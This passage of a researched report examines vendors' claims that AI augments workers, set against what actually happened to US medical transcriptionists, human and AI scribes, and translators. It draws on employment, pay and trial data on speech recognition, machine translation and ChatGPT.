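Artisan is the clearest documented case. Its billboards told companies to stop hiring people, and its chief executive defended them in *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards* (Carmichael-Jack, 2026), an essay first published in May 2026. He wrote that the slogan referred only to tedious work such as mass emailing, and that Artisan's sales software, Ava, worked alongside salespeople. He also wrote that every customer he had watched employed more people in sales and marketing a year later. He gave no figures, and companies that buy sales software may be growing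 anyway.

In the essay, which he updated when he retired the slogan in August 2026, he also announced that Artisan would hire its first human sales representative to make the phone calls. He expected that one person, working with Ava, to outperform most companies' entire teams of sales representatives. If he is right, a company using Ava would need several times as many sales to keep its whole team busy.

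Google emphasized different things to the public and to buyers. In 2018 Li told the public that Contact Center AI aimed to empower support workers. In 2020 the study for buyers attributed at least 70% of the product's value to calls and chats that would never reach a support worker. However, Li had described the Virtual Agent openly and had promised nothing about the number of jobs.

In February, Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, forecast that software would take over most of the tasks in professional work within 18 months, while the company was selling Copilot as a helper under the user's control. CXM found that Microsoft was still presenting AI as a tool that works alongside professionals at its Build conference in June, shortly before Suleyman clarified his forecast. The two messages can both be true, since Suleyman was forecasting what AI in general would do and Microsoft was describing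 a product. But an office worker who had read only the Copilot material would not have learned about the forecast.

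## What happened to medical transcriptionists after speech recognition?

American hospitals have used speech recognition in medical transcription for about 25 years, long enough to compare vendors' claims about the job with what happened to it. Employers had 97,260 transcriptionists on payroll in 1999. By 2025 there were about 42,000 jobs, even counting the self-employed, and companies commonly paid half as much for correcting a line of speech recognition output as for typing a line from scratch.

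### Two ways to use the software

Around 2000, a transcriptionist listened to a doctor's recording through a headset, paused it with a foot pedal and typed it up in a set format. The work required medical knowledge. "Ilium" (a bone in the hip) and "ileum" (part of the small intestine) sound the same, so the transcriptionist had to know which one the doctor meant. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, experienced transcriptionists also caught doctors' mistakes, such as a misspoken prescription.

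Speech recognition entered this work in two forms. Back-end software produces drafts that transcriptionists correct. Front-end software shows the text to the doctor, who corrects and signs it, leaving no work for the transcriptionist.

Front-end software spread early among radiologists and pathologists, who use a narrow vocabulary. Elsberry (2000), in *Vocal Discord*, described hospitals that were shifting the typing of imaging reports from transcriptionists to radiologists. O'Reilly, reporting on a later version for a pathology magazine, quoted a pathologist near Chicago as saying that "within three weeks of implementation, we had zero transcriptionists".

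Back-end software took longer to become useful. Mohr, Turner and colleagues (2003) found that it did not make transcriptionists or secretaries more productive, and that those in psychiatry got less done with it. In 2006, speech recognition had still reached less than 10% of its potential market, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Nuance strikes deal to acquire Dictaphone*.

### What vendors and the trade association said

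No vendor is known to have clearly promised, before hospitals adopted the software, that transcriptionists would keep their jobs. The clearest early reassurance came from the transcriptionists' trade association. In *Technology will increase value of transcriptionists* (2001), its chief executive, Claudia Tessier, predicted that software would write a first draft and transcriptionists would edit it. She expected "wonderful" opportunities for those with more sophisticated medical knowledge, but she did not extend that prediction to the rest or forecast the number of jobs.

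That autumn, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected employment of transcriptionists to grow rapidly through 2008. It did not think speech recognition would reduce the need for them by much, because someone would still have to correct the drafts.

Tessier had some reason to doubt that computers would take over. She later told Chapman (2015), in *Realistic Expectations Key to Speech Recognition Success*, that in the 1980s the industry had expected speech recognition to replace transcription in about five years. Supporters made similar predictions in the late 1990s. According to CAP Today, these failed too, because the software was hard to use and unreliable.

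Nuance, which made the Dragon dictation software, announced in February 2006 that it would buy Dictaphone, then the leading seller of medical speech recognition, for $357 million. Its chief executive, Paul Ricci, said the goal was to replace most manual transcription in healthcare with automated systems by the end of the decade. He estimated American spending on transcription at about $10 billion a year and thought Nuance's customers could save more than half of it.

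Vendors used gentler language in the trade magazines that transcription managers read. In *Shifting Gears* (Chavis, 2007), Don Fallati, an adviser at Dictaphone, said that the transcriptionist "becomes an editor rather than a typist". Ben Chigier, who ran a rival vendor called eScription, urged managers to tell transcriptionists that they had a critical role in producing documents. But Fallati also said that when a hospital no longer had enough work for its staff, larger organisations could move people to other tasks. Elsewhere, he said, the lower staffing was "part of the payback" for buying the technology.

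In a magazine interview for *Gauging Transcription's Temperature* (Hess, 2007), Kulmeet Singh, a vice president at Nuance, advised medical transcriptionists (MTs) to embrace speech recognition as a tool for doing their jobs better. He also said that if it doubled productivity for a given volume of work, "you will need half the MTs". However, he expected the volume to grow and said the industry was short of editors. Kim Buchanan of the trade association told the same magazine that she had heard for 15 years that speech recognition would eliminate her job and still didn't believe it.

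M*Modal, another large vendor, talked mainly about accuracy. In 2015 its chief scientist told Chapman that the software marked doubtful words in colour and left a gap where it could not make out the recording. He made no forecast about jobs.

The vendors' best-known statement about transcriptionists, that they would become editors, described the work well. It promised augmentation only in the sense that a person would stay in the task. Later in their interviews, the vendors also said that hospitals would need fewer people.

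### The number of jobs

The figures below are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Those for 1999 and 2025 come directly from the agency. The 2007 figure comes from David (2007), in *2007 Medical Transcription Survey*, which adds that people in the industry thought it too low. The 2016 figure comes from *Job Outlook for Medical Transcriptionists*, a careers website's copy of the agency's profile of the occupation at the time.

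| Year | Jobs | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 97,260 | Employees only |
| 2007 | 86,990 | Employees only |
| 2016 | 57,400 | Employees and the self-employed |
| 2025 | 42,000 | Employees and the self-employed |

The 2025 figure includes self-employed people and the 1999 figure doesn't, so comparing them understates the fall in the number of employees, which must have been at least 57%. The self-employed made up 5% of the total in 2016, which leaves about 54,500 employees that year. On that basis, the number of employees fell by about 1% a year between 1999 and 2007 and by about 5% a year between 2007 and 2016. Since then the whole occupation, including the self-employed, has shrunk by about 3% a year.

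The decline began before back-end software became common, during years for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics had forecast rapid growth. It sped up around the time the software became common.

The agency's later forecasts were also wrong. In 2016 it expected the occupation to lose about 2,000 jobs, or 3%, by 2026. By 2025 the occupation had lost 15,400 jobs, or 27%. The agency correctly identified speech recognition, electronic records and outsourcing as causes but underestimated their effect. It assumed that an ageing population would need more medical tests, all of which would require transcription.

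People in the industry relied on these forecasts. Chapman (2016), in *Evolve or Be Left Behind*, quoted a transcription company's chief operating officer who advised good transcriptionists not to give up on the profession, because the official forecast showed "only a 3% decline". The agency now projects a 4% decline between 2025 and 2035. If jobs keep disappearing as fast as they have since 2016, about 30,000 will remain in 2035. Government economists don't sell speech software, so their errors show that an impact statement can be badly wrong without intent to mislead.

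### Pay

The median transcriptionist earned $40,410 in May 2025, 21% less than the median of $50,980 for all workers. In May 2016 the median transcriptionist earned $35,720, about 4% less than the median for all workers of about $37,000.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the median medical transcriptionist earned $11.67 an hour in 1999. Consumer prices rose by about 93% between 1999 and May 2025, so that wage would be worth about $22.50 in 2025. The median transcriptionist earned $19.43 an hour that year, 14% less after inflation.

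Pay fell recently partly because the best-paid jobs, in hospitals, disappeared fastest. Hospital transcriptionists earned a median of $46,750 in 2025. Transcription companies, which the agency groups with temporary help firms, paid a median of $33,280, only 5% more than in 2016, although prices had risen by about a third.

#### From typed lines to edited lines

Most transcriptionists are paid by the line, usually 65 characters. In 1999 those paid this way earned about 7 to 9 cents a line. Kivi (2018), in *Let's Do the Math*, remembers 10 or 11 cents as common in the following decade. When companies moved transcriptionists from typing to editing, they typically halved the rate because they expected each person to process twice as many lines. Translators heard the same argument when they moved to post-editing.

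In *MTs Seek a Fair Shake* (Eramo, 2012), a transcriptionist at a small Oregon hospital said she still received 9 cents for a typed line, as she had in the early 1990s, but editing now made up 90% of her work and paid 5 cents a line. In late 2020 the trade magazine For The Record reported that the typical rate for an edited line was still 50 to 60% of the rate for a typed one.

Halving the rate per line leaves hourly earnings unchanged only if output doubles. Nuance's Singh put the potential productivity gain at 50 to 150%. Two employers reported smaller gains. Advanced Healthcare, a group of 14 Wisconsin clinics, told Chavis that productivity had risen by 35 to 40% overall but by only 10 to 15% among its fastest typists. A large hospital system in Orlando told Eramo that it had gained 25%. The table shows how each gain would change hourly earnings if the rate per line fell by half.

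| Source of the figure | Gain in lines per hour | Change in hourly earnings at half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin clinics, fastest typists | 10–15% | –45% to –43% |
| Orlando hospital system | 25% | –38% |
| Wisconsin clinics, all transcriptionists | 35–40% | –33% to –30% |
| Nuance's estimate | 50–150% | –25% to +25% |

The cut therefore hit the best transcriptionists hardest. It was avoidable, since the Orlando hospital paid the same incentive for an edited line as for a typed one.

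In 2018, Kivi converted per-line pay rates into hourly earnings. Someone typing 150 lines an hour at 8 cents a line earned $12. Software reports suggested that editors processed 250 to 350 lines an hour, but the reports left out the time needed to open and close documents. Kivi estimated the true speed at 200 to 240 lines, which paid $8 to $9.60 an hour at 4 cents a line. That February, one large company cut its editing rate to 3 cents. At that rate, the same editors would earn $6 to $7.20 an hour, less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

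Kivi works for a company that uses only American transcriptionists and competes with firms that send work abroad, so he has an interest in describing their pay as dismal. His figures are also well below the official median for transcription companies in 2016, about $15 an hour. They probably describe the worst-paid end of the trade, and the official figure leaves out self-employed contractors. But 13 transcriptionists made a similar complaint in May 2012, when they sued Transcend Services, alleging that it paid them less than the minimum wage because it counted only the time their hands were on the keyboard. The case was still pending when Eramo wrote about it.

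Buyers kept some of the savings. One health centre told Radiology Today (2008) that its cost had fallen from about 18 cents a line to 11 or 12 cents after it adopted a system with speech recognition. Singh encouraged hospitals to expect transcription companies to lower their prices by 5 to 10% or more every year.

Employers set pay for editing as if it were easier than transcribing, but several people who did both disagreed. One told Eramo that editing was more complex and should pay more. David's interviews suggest that the two tasks require different skills, and that a good typist may be a poor editor. Autor and Thompson's argument about expertise implies higher hourly pay for work that still needs an expert, so either editing needed less expertise than these transcriptionists thought, or weak demand for their work kept pay down despite the expertise it required.

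### How much did speech recognition cause?

Kivi reports that by 2018 most national transcription companies used back-end software for at least 85% of their work. If the whole trade used it for 85% of its work and the volume of transcription stayed the same, working 25 to 50% faster on that share, the typical range vendors gave Chavis, would reduce the number of people needed by 17 to 28%. Doubling their speed would reduce it by about 42%. The number of transcriptionists has fallen by at least 57% since 1999, so back-end software cannot explain the whole fall. Any growth in medical records would make the unexplained part larger.

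Front-end software probably accounts for some of the rest. The chief operating officer of Landmark Transcription told Chapman in 2016 that this kind in particular had reduced the need for transcriptionists. But its effect is hard to separate from that of electronic health records, which hospitals and clinics were installing in the same years. These systems fill in patient details automatically and let doctors choose diagnoses and procedures from menus, so doctors dictate less. Singh said in 2007 that vendors sold electronic records by promising lower transcription costs, but that costs rarely fell because few doctors used the systems. Where transcription did fall, he said, doctors were using front-end speech recognition to enter their notes. If he was right, each technology reduced transcription more because of the other, so the lost jobs can't be divided neatly between them. Singh's company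 sold the speech software, which gave him a reason to stress its part.

Offshoring took some jobs too. Buchanan had heard in 2007 that 5 to 10% of outsourced American transcription work went abroad, up from 3 to 4% in 2002. That increase is too small to explain much of the decline up to 2007. The share after 2007 is unknown, but Kivi says cheap foreign labour and speech recognition "devastated" the American trade. These two causes also overlap. A manager at the Orlando hospital told Eramo that companies often hired Americans to correct drafts until the software had learned a doctor's voice, and then sent the editing abroad.

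Changes in job titles may exaggerate the decline. David found people doing this work as "speech editors", "quality analysts" and "medical secretaries", and if an employer reports them under another occupation, the count of transcriptionists falls even though nobody has been dismissed. In the official figures, hospitals employed about 16,000 transcriptionists in 2016 and about 4,600 in 2025, while the number in physicians' offices rose from about 13,800 to 16,400. That rise is surprising, because front-end software and electronic records spread to physicians' offices too. It may partly reflect how employers classify staff who also answer phones and greet patients.

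Retirements made it easier for employers to cut jobs. In 2007 David described an ageing workforce with no younger generation to replace it, so companies could shrink as people retired. But a shortage of willing workers does not explain the lost jobs. It would have pushed pay up, and employers came to want fewer transcriptionists than the trade could supply. Buchanan and Singh both told Hess in 2007 that the industry was short of people, but by 2012 Kivi was describing a "flood" of people looking for work, and in 2018 he wrote that a single vacancy drew hundreds of qualified applicants within a day. A Florida college closed its transcription programme after the share of graduates who found jobs straight away fell from 100% to about 50%.

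### AI scribes and the minutes they save

The newest software, the AI scribe, replaces dictation by recording the conversation between doctor and patient and drafting a note, which the doctor checks and signs. Microsoft, which bought Nuance in 2022, sells one of the best known, Dragon Ambient eXperience (DAX) Copilot. Vendors mostly promise to save doctors time. Nuance claims in a data sheet an average saving of 7 minutes per visit, a halving of documentation time, and five extra appointments per clinic day. Microsoft's *DAX Copilot* page gives a saving of 5 minutes per visit, based on the company's own survey of 879 clinicians in July 2024.

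The first randomised trials found much smaller savings. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to DAX, a rival called Nabla or their usual way of working. The trial ran for two months from November 2024, and the researchers used computer logs, not doctors' recollections, to measure time spent on notes. The table compares each tool with usual care.

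| | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which doctors used it | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Change in time spent on each note | –1.7% | –9.5% |
| Plausible range (95% confidence interval) | –9.4% to +5.9% | –17.2% to –1.8% |

The result for DAX is compatible with no time saving. Nabla did save time, but only a little. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors with Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while the usual-care group also got 18 seconds faster. The software therefore accounts for a saving of about 23 seconds per note. If all of that came from the visits in which doctors used Nabla, each use saved about 80 seconds.

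These doctors spent less than five minutes on a note to begin with, so they could not have saved 5 or 7 minutes by this measure. The vendors' figures may include other time, such as typing during the visit. But Microsoft's figure relies on users' memories, and people who answer a company's survey about its product may like it more than most users do. The trial also has limits. UCLA Health notes that it covered one academic medical centre for a short time. Doctors with more practice might save more time.

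Both tools appeared to reduce burnout and mental workload slightly, but the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. Afshar, Baumann and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reached a similar result in a second randomised trial. They gave an AI scribe to 66 clinicians in three randomly chosen waves of 22, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Consultant360 reports that clinicians became less exhausted and spent less time on notes, but their professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. The software company contributed no money, according to Afshar and Baumann's 2026 slides, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*.

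A much larger, non-randomized study followed in 2026. It compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 at the same institutions who did not, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) puts the time saved at 13 to 16 minutes per eight-hour session, with no significant change in after-hours work. Users saw about half an extra patient a week, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. Nuance's claim would mean 20 extra patients for a doctor who holds clinic four days a week. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports that the researchers suggested doctors spent some of the saved time on other work, such as checking notes and answering patients' messages.

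Simulations show much larger time savings than studies of real visits. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that AI scribes cut documentation time by 69% in simulated visits. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a study of real visits, found that doctors saved 73 seconds per visit, or 28%, when they used the tool. Doctors chose when to use it, so they may have picked the visits that suited it, but the saving is close to the 80 seconds implied by the UCLA trial.

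### Human scribes

Even if an AI scribe saves doctors little or no time, it could still replace the people who used to write their notes, provided that doctors find it about as good and clinics find it cheaper.

Human scribes, who accompany a doctor or listen remotely and enter the note, are the people most directly exposed. Some of the work that transcriptionists lost had moved to them. The manager of the closed Florida programme told Chapman in 2016 that emergency departments and many physicians were hiring scribes. A scribe programme in two academic emergency departments cut the time doctors spent documenting by 36%, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*.

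The number of human scribes who have lost work to AI is unknown, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no separate figure for them and no other reliable count has turned up. The decline to 42,000 transcription jobs in 2025 is not a good substitute, because most of it came before AI scribes were common and the agency's survey pools three years of answers. The Wisconsin trial offers one small sign that the software can replace a person. According to its registry entry, as copied by Syfrah, the trial excluded clinicians who had a virtual scribe and were unwilling to give up the service.

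A trained specialist once checked each DAX note before the doctor saw it, according to an article Nuance paid for in the Boston Globe. Doctors in the UCLA trial received the drafts directly and checked them themselves. They reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors, most often omissions and wrong pronouns.

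## What happened to translators after machine translation?

In 2012, Franz Och predicted on Google's blog that translation experts would become more crucial. His prediction depends on machine translation increasing international exchange, and on the extra exchange creating work for experts. He had in mind "nuanced or mission-critical" translation, at which he thought nothing beat a person.

International exchange did increase. Google Translate had more than 200 million monthly users when Och wrote and now has over a billion, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), an article on a Swedish news site. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018), which used data that eBay supplied, found that exports on the online marketplace rose by 17.5% after eBay introduced machine translation.

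The link between more trade and more work for expert translators looks much weaker, since eBay's buyers and sellers can trade through the software without hiring a translator. Frey reports that the American translation industry's revenue grew by 10%, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. Consumer prices rose by about 18% over the same period, so revenue fell by about 6% after inflation.

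### The jobs that never appeared

The main evidence on American translators comes from Llanos-Paredes and Frey, who compared 695 local labour markets in the period after 2010, when Google released Translate as a mobile app. They measured the software's use in each area by local interest in Google Translate, based on Google searches. They summarised the study for VoxEU in March 2025.

A simple comparison of this kind can mislead. A city with many new immigrants may search for Google Translate more often and also hire more interpreters, which would hide some of the damage to employment. In another city, a large exporter may close for reasons unrelated to software and lay off its translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey used two standard methods to address these problems.

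The negative relationship between Google Translate use and translator employment held up under two checks. The first used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people in an area use the software but doesn't otherwise affect translators' jobs. Researchers then count only the differences in use that the instrument explains, which leaves out other causes such as immigration or a closed factory. The second was a placebo regression, in which researchers repeat the calculation where they should find no effect, for example on an occupation that has nothing to do with languages. If an effect appears, something is wrong with the method.

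Comparing areas shows how much more slowly translator employment grows as use of machine translation rises. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the study, gives a slowdown of 0.7 percentage points for every 1% rise in use. To get a national total, researchers have to apply such a rate to the growth in use across the whole country. Frey's total is about 28,000 jobs that would otherwise have existed. There were 78,300 interpreters and translators in 2023, so on this estimate the occupation was about a quarter smaller than the 106,000 or so it would have reached.

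The size of the total effect is less certain than its direction. If translators who lost clients in high-use cities found work in low-use cities, comparing the cities would count the move partly as a loss. Many translators also work for clients elsewhere, so Google Translate use where they live may not reflect their clients' use. That would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

According to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a short magazine summary, the study also found that translators' wages dipped after Google Translate appeared and later recovered, as translators moved to complex work that the software could not handle. If so, Och was partly right, at least for some years, about the experts who stayed in the profession.

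Machine translation also affected people who are not translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that it reduced employers' demand for skills in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Frey adds that the decline was milder in information technology and engineering. Counts of translators do not capture this drop in demand, because they exclude workers such as a sales assistant hired for her Spanish.

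### Do Google searches reflect professional translation?

Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation-software company Bureau Works, has criticised the study in *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, an article by Gomes on the company's website. He argues that ordinary people use Google Translate to read web pages, while large companies buy most professional translation through long-term contracts with vendors. On this view, search interest reflects what tourists and students do and is a poor measure of the market for translators.

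Search interest is a crude measure of professional use, which normally weakens a statistical relationship. If searches had nothing to do with the demand for translators, areas with many searches would have gained or lost translators at about the same rate as other areas. A misleading negative relationship would arise only if search interest went together with something else that harms translators, and the instrumental variable and placebo regressions are meant to detect that.

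Fairman also objects that agencies rarely advertise jobs, because they rely on freelancers they already know. However, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used job advertisements to measure demand for language skills, and local employment data to measure translators' jobs. According to Coconote, the employment data came from the American Community Survey. Household surveys like this one can include freelancers.

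It is harder to dismiss his remaining point, that clients can hire translators anywhere and some of the 28,000 jobs may therefore exist in Brazil or Vietnam. This would not explain why American areas with more interest in Google Translate did worse than others, since cheap foreign translators compete with all of them. But it matters for judging Och, who was not writing about Americans in particular. More than 92% of Google Translate's traffic in 2012 came from outside the United States.

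Fairman concludes, "It's not about fewer jobs. It's about different jobs, smarter tools". The same page advertises the company's software with the slogan "Translate twice as fast impeccably". If the software doubles translators' speed, clients would have to order twice as much human translation to keep all of them employed. Fairman gives no figures to suggest that they do.

### Freelancers before and after ChatGPT

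Records from freelance platforms show what clients paid people to translate, so they provide a test that does not depend on searches. In 2016 and 2017 Google moved Translate to neural networks, which made it much better. Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* points out that Google first used the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, for translation in 2017. Translators therefore faced this kind of competition five years before most other office workers.

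*AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, treats Google's upgrade as a natural experiment. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. After the upgrade, clients on a large freelance platform bought fewer human translations, and individual translators got fewer orders. An earlier version, *Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?*, describes a considerable drop for the languages that the new system could translate.

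Clients cut back more on analytical texts than on those with cultural or emotional content, so Och was right to distinguish routine from nuanced translation. But he expected nuanced translation to grow, and the paper found only that clients cut it less than routine translation.

These results answer Fairman's objection only for clients who use freelance platforms. Large companies that buy translation on long contracts may have behaved differently.

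#### The 29.7% fall in earnings

In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) studied what happened to freelancers on a large platform after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They collected work histories from May 2022 to October 2023, leaving out the months around the release. Their comparison group was construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could hardly do at the time. They paired translators, and separately web developers, with designers who had similar experience, prices, ratings and numbers of past jobs.

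| Change relative to construction designers | Translators | Web developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs accepted per month | –9.0% | +6.4% |
| Monthly earnings from those jobs | –29.7% | +66.5% |
| People in the matched sample, including designers | 2,276 | 3,139 |

The comparison is valid only if the groups would have followed similar trends without ChatGPT. Qiao and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends in the months before its release. Their results also held when they allowed each market to have its own trend. Translators' losses grew over time, especially after March 2023, when OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4.

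The estimated 29.7% fall in earnings may depend partly on the currency unit. Qiao and colleagues used logarithms of earnings, which turn changes into approximate percentages, but zero has no logarithm. Before matching, most monthly records showed no earnings, because the translators had taken a translation job in only about a fifth of them. Researchers often handle zeros by adding 1 to every amount. If Qiao and colleagues did this with earnings in dollars, a shift from one job at the average price of $320 to no job in about six of every hundred monthly records would produce their estimate. If earnings were in cents, the same shift would produce an estimated fall of 47%.

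The 9.0% fall in jobs is probably an underestimate for a related reason. Adding 1 to each job count makes the loss of a translator's only job in a month count as a fall of half. It would also be wrong to divide one figure by the other and conclude that pay per job fell by more than a fifth. The study does establish that translators lost a good deal of paid work to ChatGPT within a year, while web developers gained.

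Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast with a model in which freelancers compete for a limited amount of work. Better AI lets them finish each job faster, but it also takes some of the work away. While the AI is weak, the time saved matters more, so freelancers gain from each improvement. Beyond a certain point, every improvement hurts them. To test this, the researchers measured the effects of ChatGPT's first version and of GPT-4 separately in eleven more occupations. Some occupations went from gaining to losing, but none went the other way.

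If this model is right, translation had probably passed the turning point by 2017, when freelancers were already losing orders because of Google's upgrade. In that case, a promise that better software would help translators would have been out of date before ChatGPT existed.

#### Other evidence from the platforms

The number of new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to an Oxford index of online work cited in the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026). *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that demand fell at once in the parts of a freelance market affected by AI, while freelancers left slowly and in smaller numbers, so more people competed for each remaining job.

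Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports smaller losses on the platform Upwork, where freelancers in fields such as copy-editing and proofreading got 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less. The study covered only the first six to eight months and did not single out translators. Upwork freelancers with the strongest records lost the most, and Qiao and colleagues similarly found that experienced translators were more likely than beginners to leave the market.

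Company spending records cannot yet add much about translators. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, the business expense company that employs Stevens. The data show payments to Upwork or Fiverr but not what the freelancer did, so translators are grouped with designers and programmers. Among companies that used freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT, the share of spending that went to those marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the companies that paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later. The companies that had relied on freelancers most spent only 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance spending. For translation, Stevens relies on earlier research, which found that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50%.

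These results also show how weak the evidence was for Lightcast's claim, in a press release of 26 April 2023, that AI was a partner for translators and not a replacement. The press release came out five months after ChatGPT but relied on *Not lost in translation*, a study from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that counted online job advertisements for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019. The newest advertisement was more than three years old. Freelancers would hardly have shown up in such data anyway, if Fairman is right about how agencies find them.

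### Post-editing and who keeps the saved time

Many translators kept working, but on different terms. Usually, a client sends a text to an agency, which used to pass it to a freelancer to translate. The agency now runs the text through translation software first, then sends the freelancer both the original and the machine's draft. The freelancer compares them sentence by sentence, corrects mistakes and improves the style. The agency pays less per word or minute of video because it expects the work to go faster.

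Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said that agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

Whether translators earn less per hour depends on how much faster they work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) measured this in an experiment with 300 professional translators recruited through Freelancer and Fiverr. Each translated six short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Merali randomly assigned most of them to one of 13 AI models and asked the rest to work without AI. He paid everyone $10 for the six texts, plus a $2 bonus for each high-quality translation, as judged by three experienced translators.

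People without AI took about 10 minutes per text, and people with it took just under 7, or 31% less. Quality rose slightly, but the difference could have been due to chance. With a model trained with ten times as much computing power, translators were 12.3% faster, got higher grades and earned 16.1% more per minute.

AI raised translators' earnings in Merali's study because Merali paid the same for each text however long it took. But agencies that pay for post-editing have cut the rate. A person who needs 31% less time per text can finish 45% more texts an hour, and the table combines this gain with the rate cuts that the Financial Times reported.

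| Work | Cut in rate | Speed needed to earn as much per hour as before | Change in hourly earnings if translators work 45% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in Merali's experiment | None | Same speed | +45% |
| Legal, financial and academic texts | About 50% | 2 times as fast | –27% |
| Czech subtitles | 70% | 3.3 times as fast | –56% |

With the speed gain Merali measured, translators earn more per hour only if agencies cut rates by less than 31%. Today's models are stronger than the ones he tested in 2024, so some post-editors may now work twice as fast. But agencies can notice this and cut their rates again.

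The experiment may also overstate the gain in real work. It used ten-minute texts, while a contract or a novel requires consistency over many pages. The comparison group produced only 108 translations, against 1,392 done with AI. Some participants also seem to have checked very little. They could earn at most about $3.67 per text, so even at maximum pay, the average earnings of $1.18 per minute would mean finishing a text in about three minutes. The average text took more than twice as long, so the earnings figure probably reflects a minority who finished very quickly, perhaps by submitting the machine's draft almost unchanged.

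Translators who check machine drafts thoroughly describe a different experience. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that he had to examine the original and the draft at the same time, which he called "two or three times harder than pure translation work". When translators are paid by the word, those who check less earn more per hour. Another translator said she had to rush to protect her hourly earnings and was afraid of letting errors through.

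*Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) helps explain why the same software can please some translators and anger others. The translators studied found uses for generative AI in their own work, but objected when agencies treated the machine's draft as nearly finished and hired them only to fix it. The researchers compare this to piece work, in which an employer divides a skilled job into small standard units and pays for each. Whether translators use AI in their own work or fix its drafts for an agency, a person stays in the task and gets help from software, so both arrangements meet the weakest definition of augmentation.

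#### Who does the correcting

Translators' accounts suggest that post-editing has made the job less demanding and worse paid. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing work, and that people with less skill and experience are taking it instead. This fits Autor and Thompson's argument that pay falls when a tool removes a job's expert tasks and more people can do the rest. If the software had taken only the easy parts, the job could have become more demanding and better paid.

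Merali also found larger speed gains among less skilled translators. With each tenfold increase in computing power, the less skilled half became 21.1% faster and the more skilled half 4.9% faster. But he measured skill by how quickly people finished a first text without AI, so the less skilled half may have included some slow, careful translators.

The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping post-editing, the human check of machine translations, because they are satisfied with the machine's output. According to Colliander's article, errors get harder to notice as the machine's text sounds more natural. So Och may have been right that experts matter for important texts, but translators may still not benefit, because clients who can't see mistakes have little reason to pay someone to look for them.

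### Pay and jobs in the official figures

The Financial Times reports that typical wages for translators are now consistently below the average for the US economy for the first time. This seems to conflict with Bureau of Labor Statistics data, which show that the median interpreter or translator earned $60,170 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all occupations.

The most likely explanation is that they compare translators' pay with different measures, the median and the average. Half of all workers earn less than the median, but in the United States the highest earners pull the average far above it. Translators can therefore earn more than the median and still less than the average.

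The two agree on the trend. Slator reports that the median interpreter or translator earned $46,120 in May 2016, compared with $37,040 for all workers. That lead over the typical worker shrank from 25% to 18% in nine years. Interpreters' and translators' pay rose by 30% while prices rose by about a third, so their pay fell slightly after inflation. The typical American worker's pay rose slightly after inflation. The Financial Times dates the start of the relative decline to around 2010, when Google Translate took off.

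Neither figure is good evidence about the people who do post-editing. Both leave out the self-employed, so a freelancer whose subtitle rate fell by 70% has no effect on the median. The government's figure also includes interpreters. Government agencies paid a median of $74,320, hospitals $63,000 and schools and colleges $61,230. Many of their employees interpret for defendants, patients and parents, and Google Translate has replaced less of that work than of document translation.

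Self-employed people held nearly all the jobs lost between 2023 and 2025. Slator gives the government's 2016 total and the self-employed share, which extends the comparison back to that year.

| | 2016 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interpreters and translators | 68,200 | 78,300 | 73,900 |
| Self-employed share | 22% | 32% | 28% |
| Self-employed (approximate) | 15,000 | 25,100 | 20,700 |
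| Employees (approximate) | 53,200 | 53,200 | 53,200 |

The three figures for employees are identical partly by chance, because the shares are rounded, and they may miss changes in the years between. The Financial Times finds that the number of employed translators has fallen markedly over the past five years, and their share of all American jobs is almost 20% below its peak. Still, employers seem to have had no more interpreters and translators in 2025 than in 2016. Freelancers accounted for both the growth up to 2023 and the later decline.

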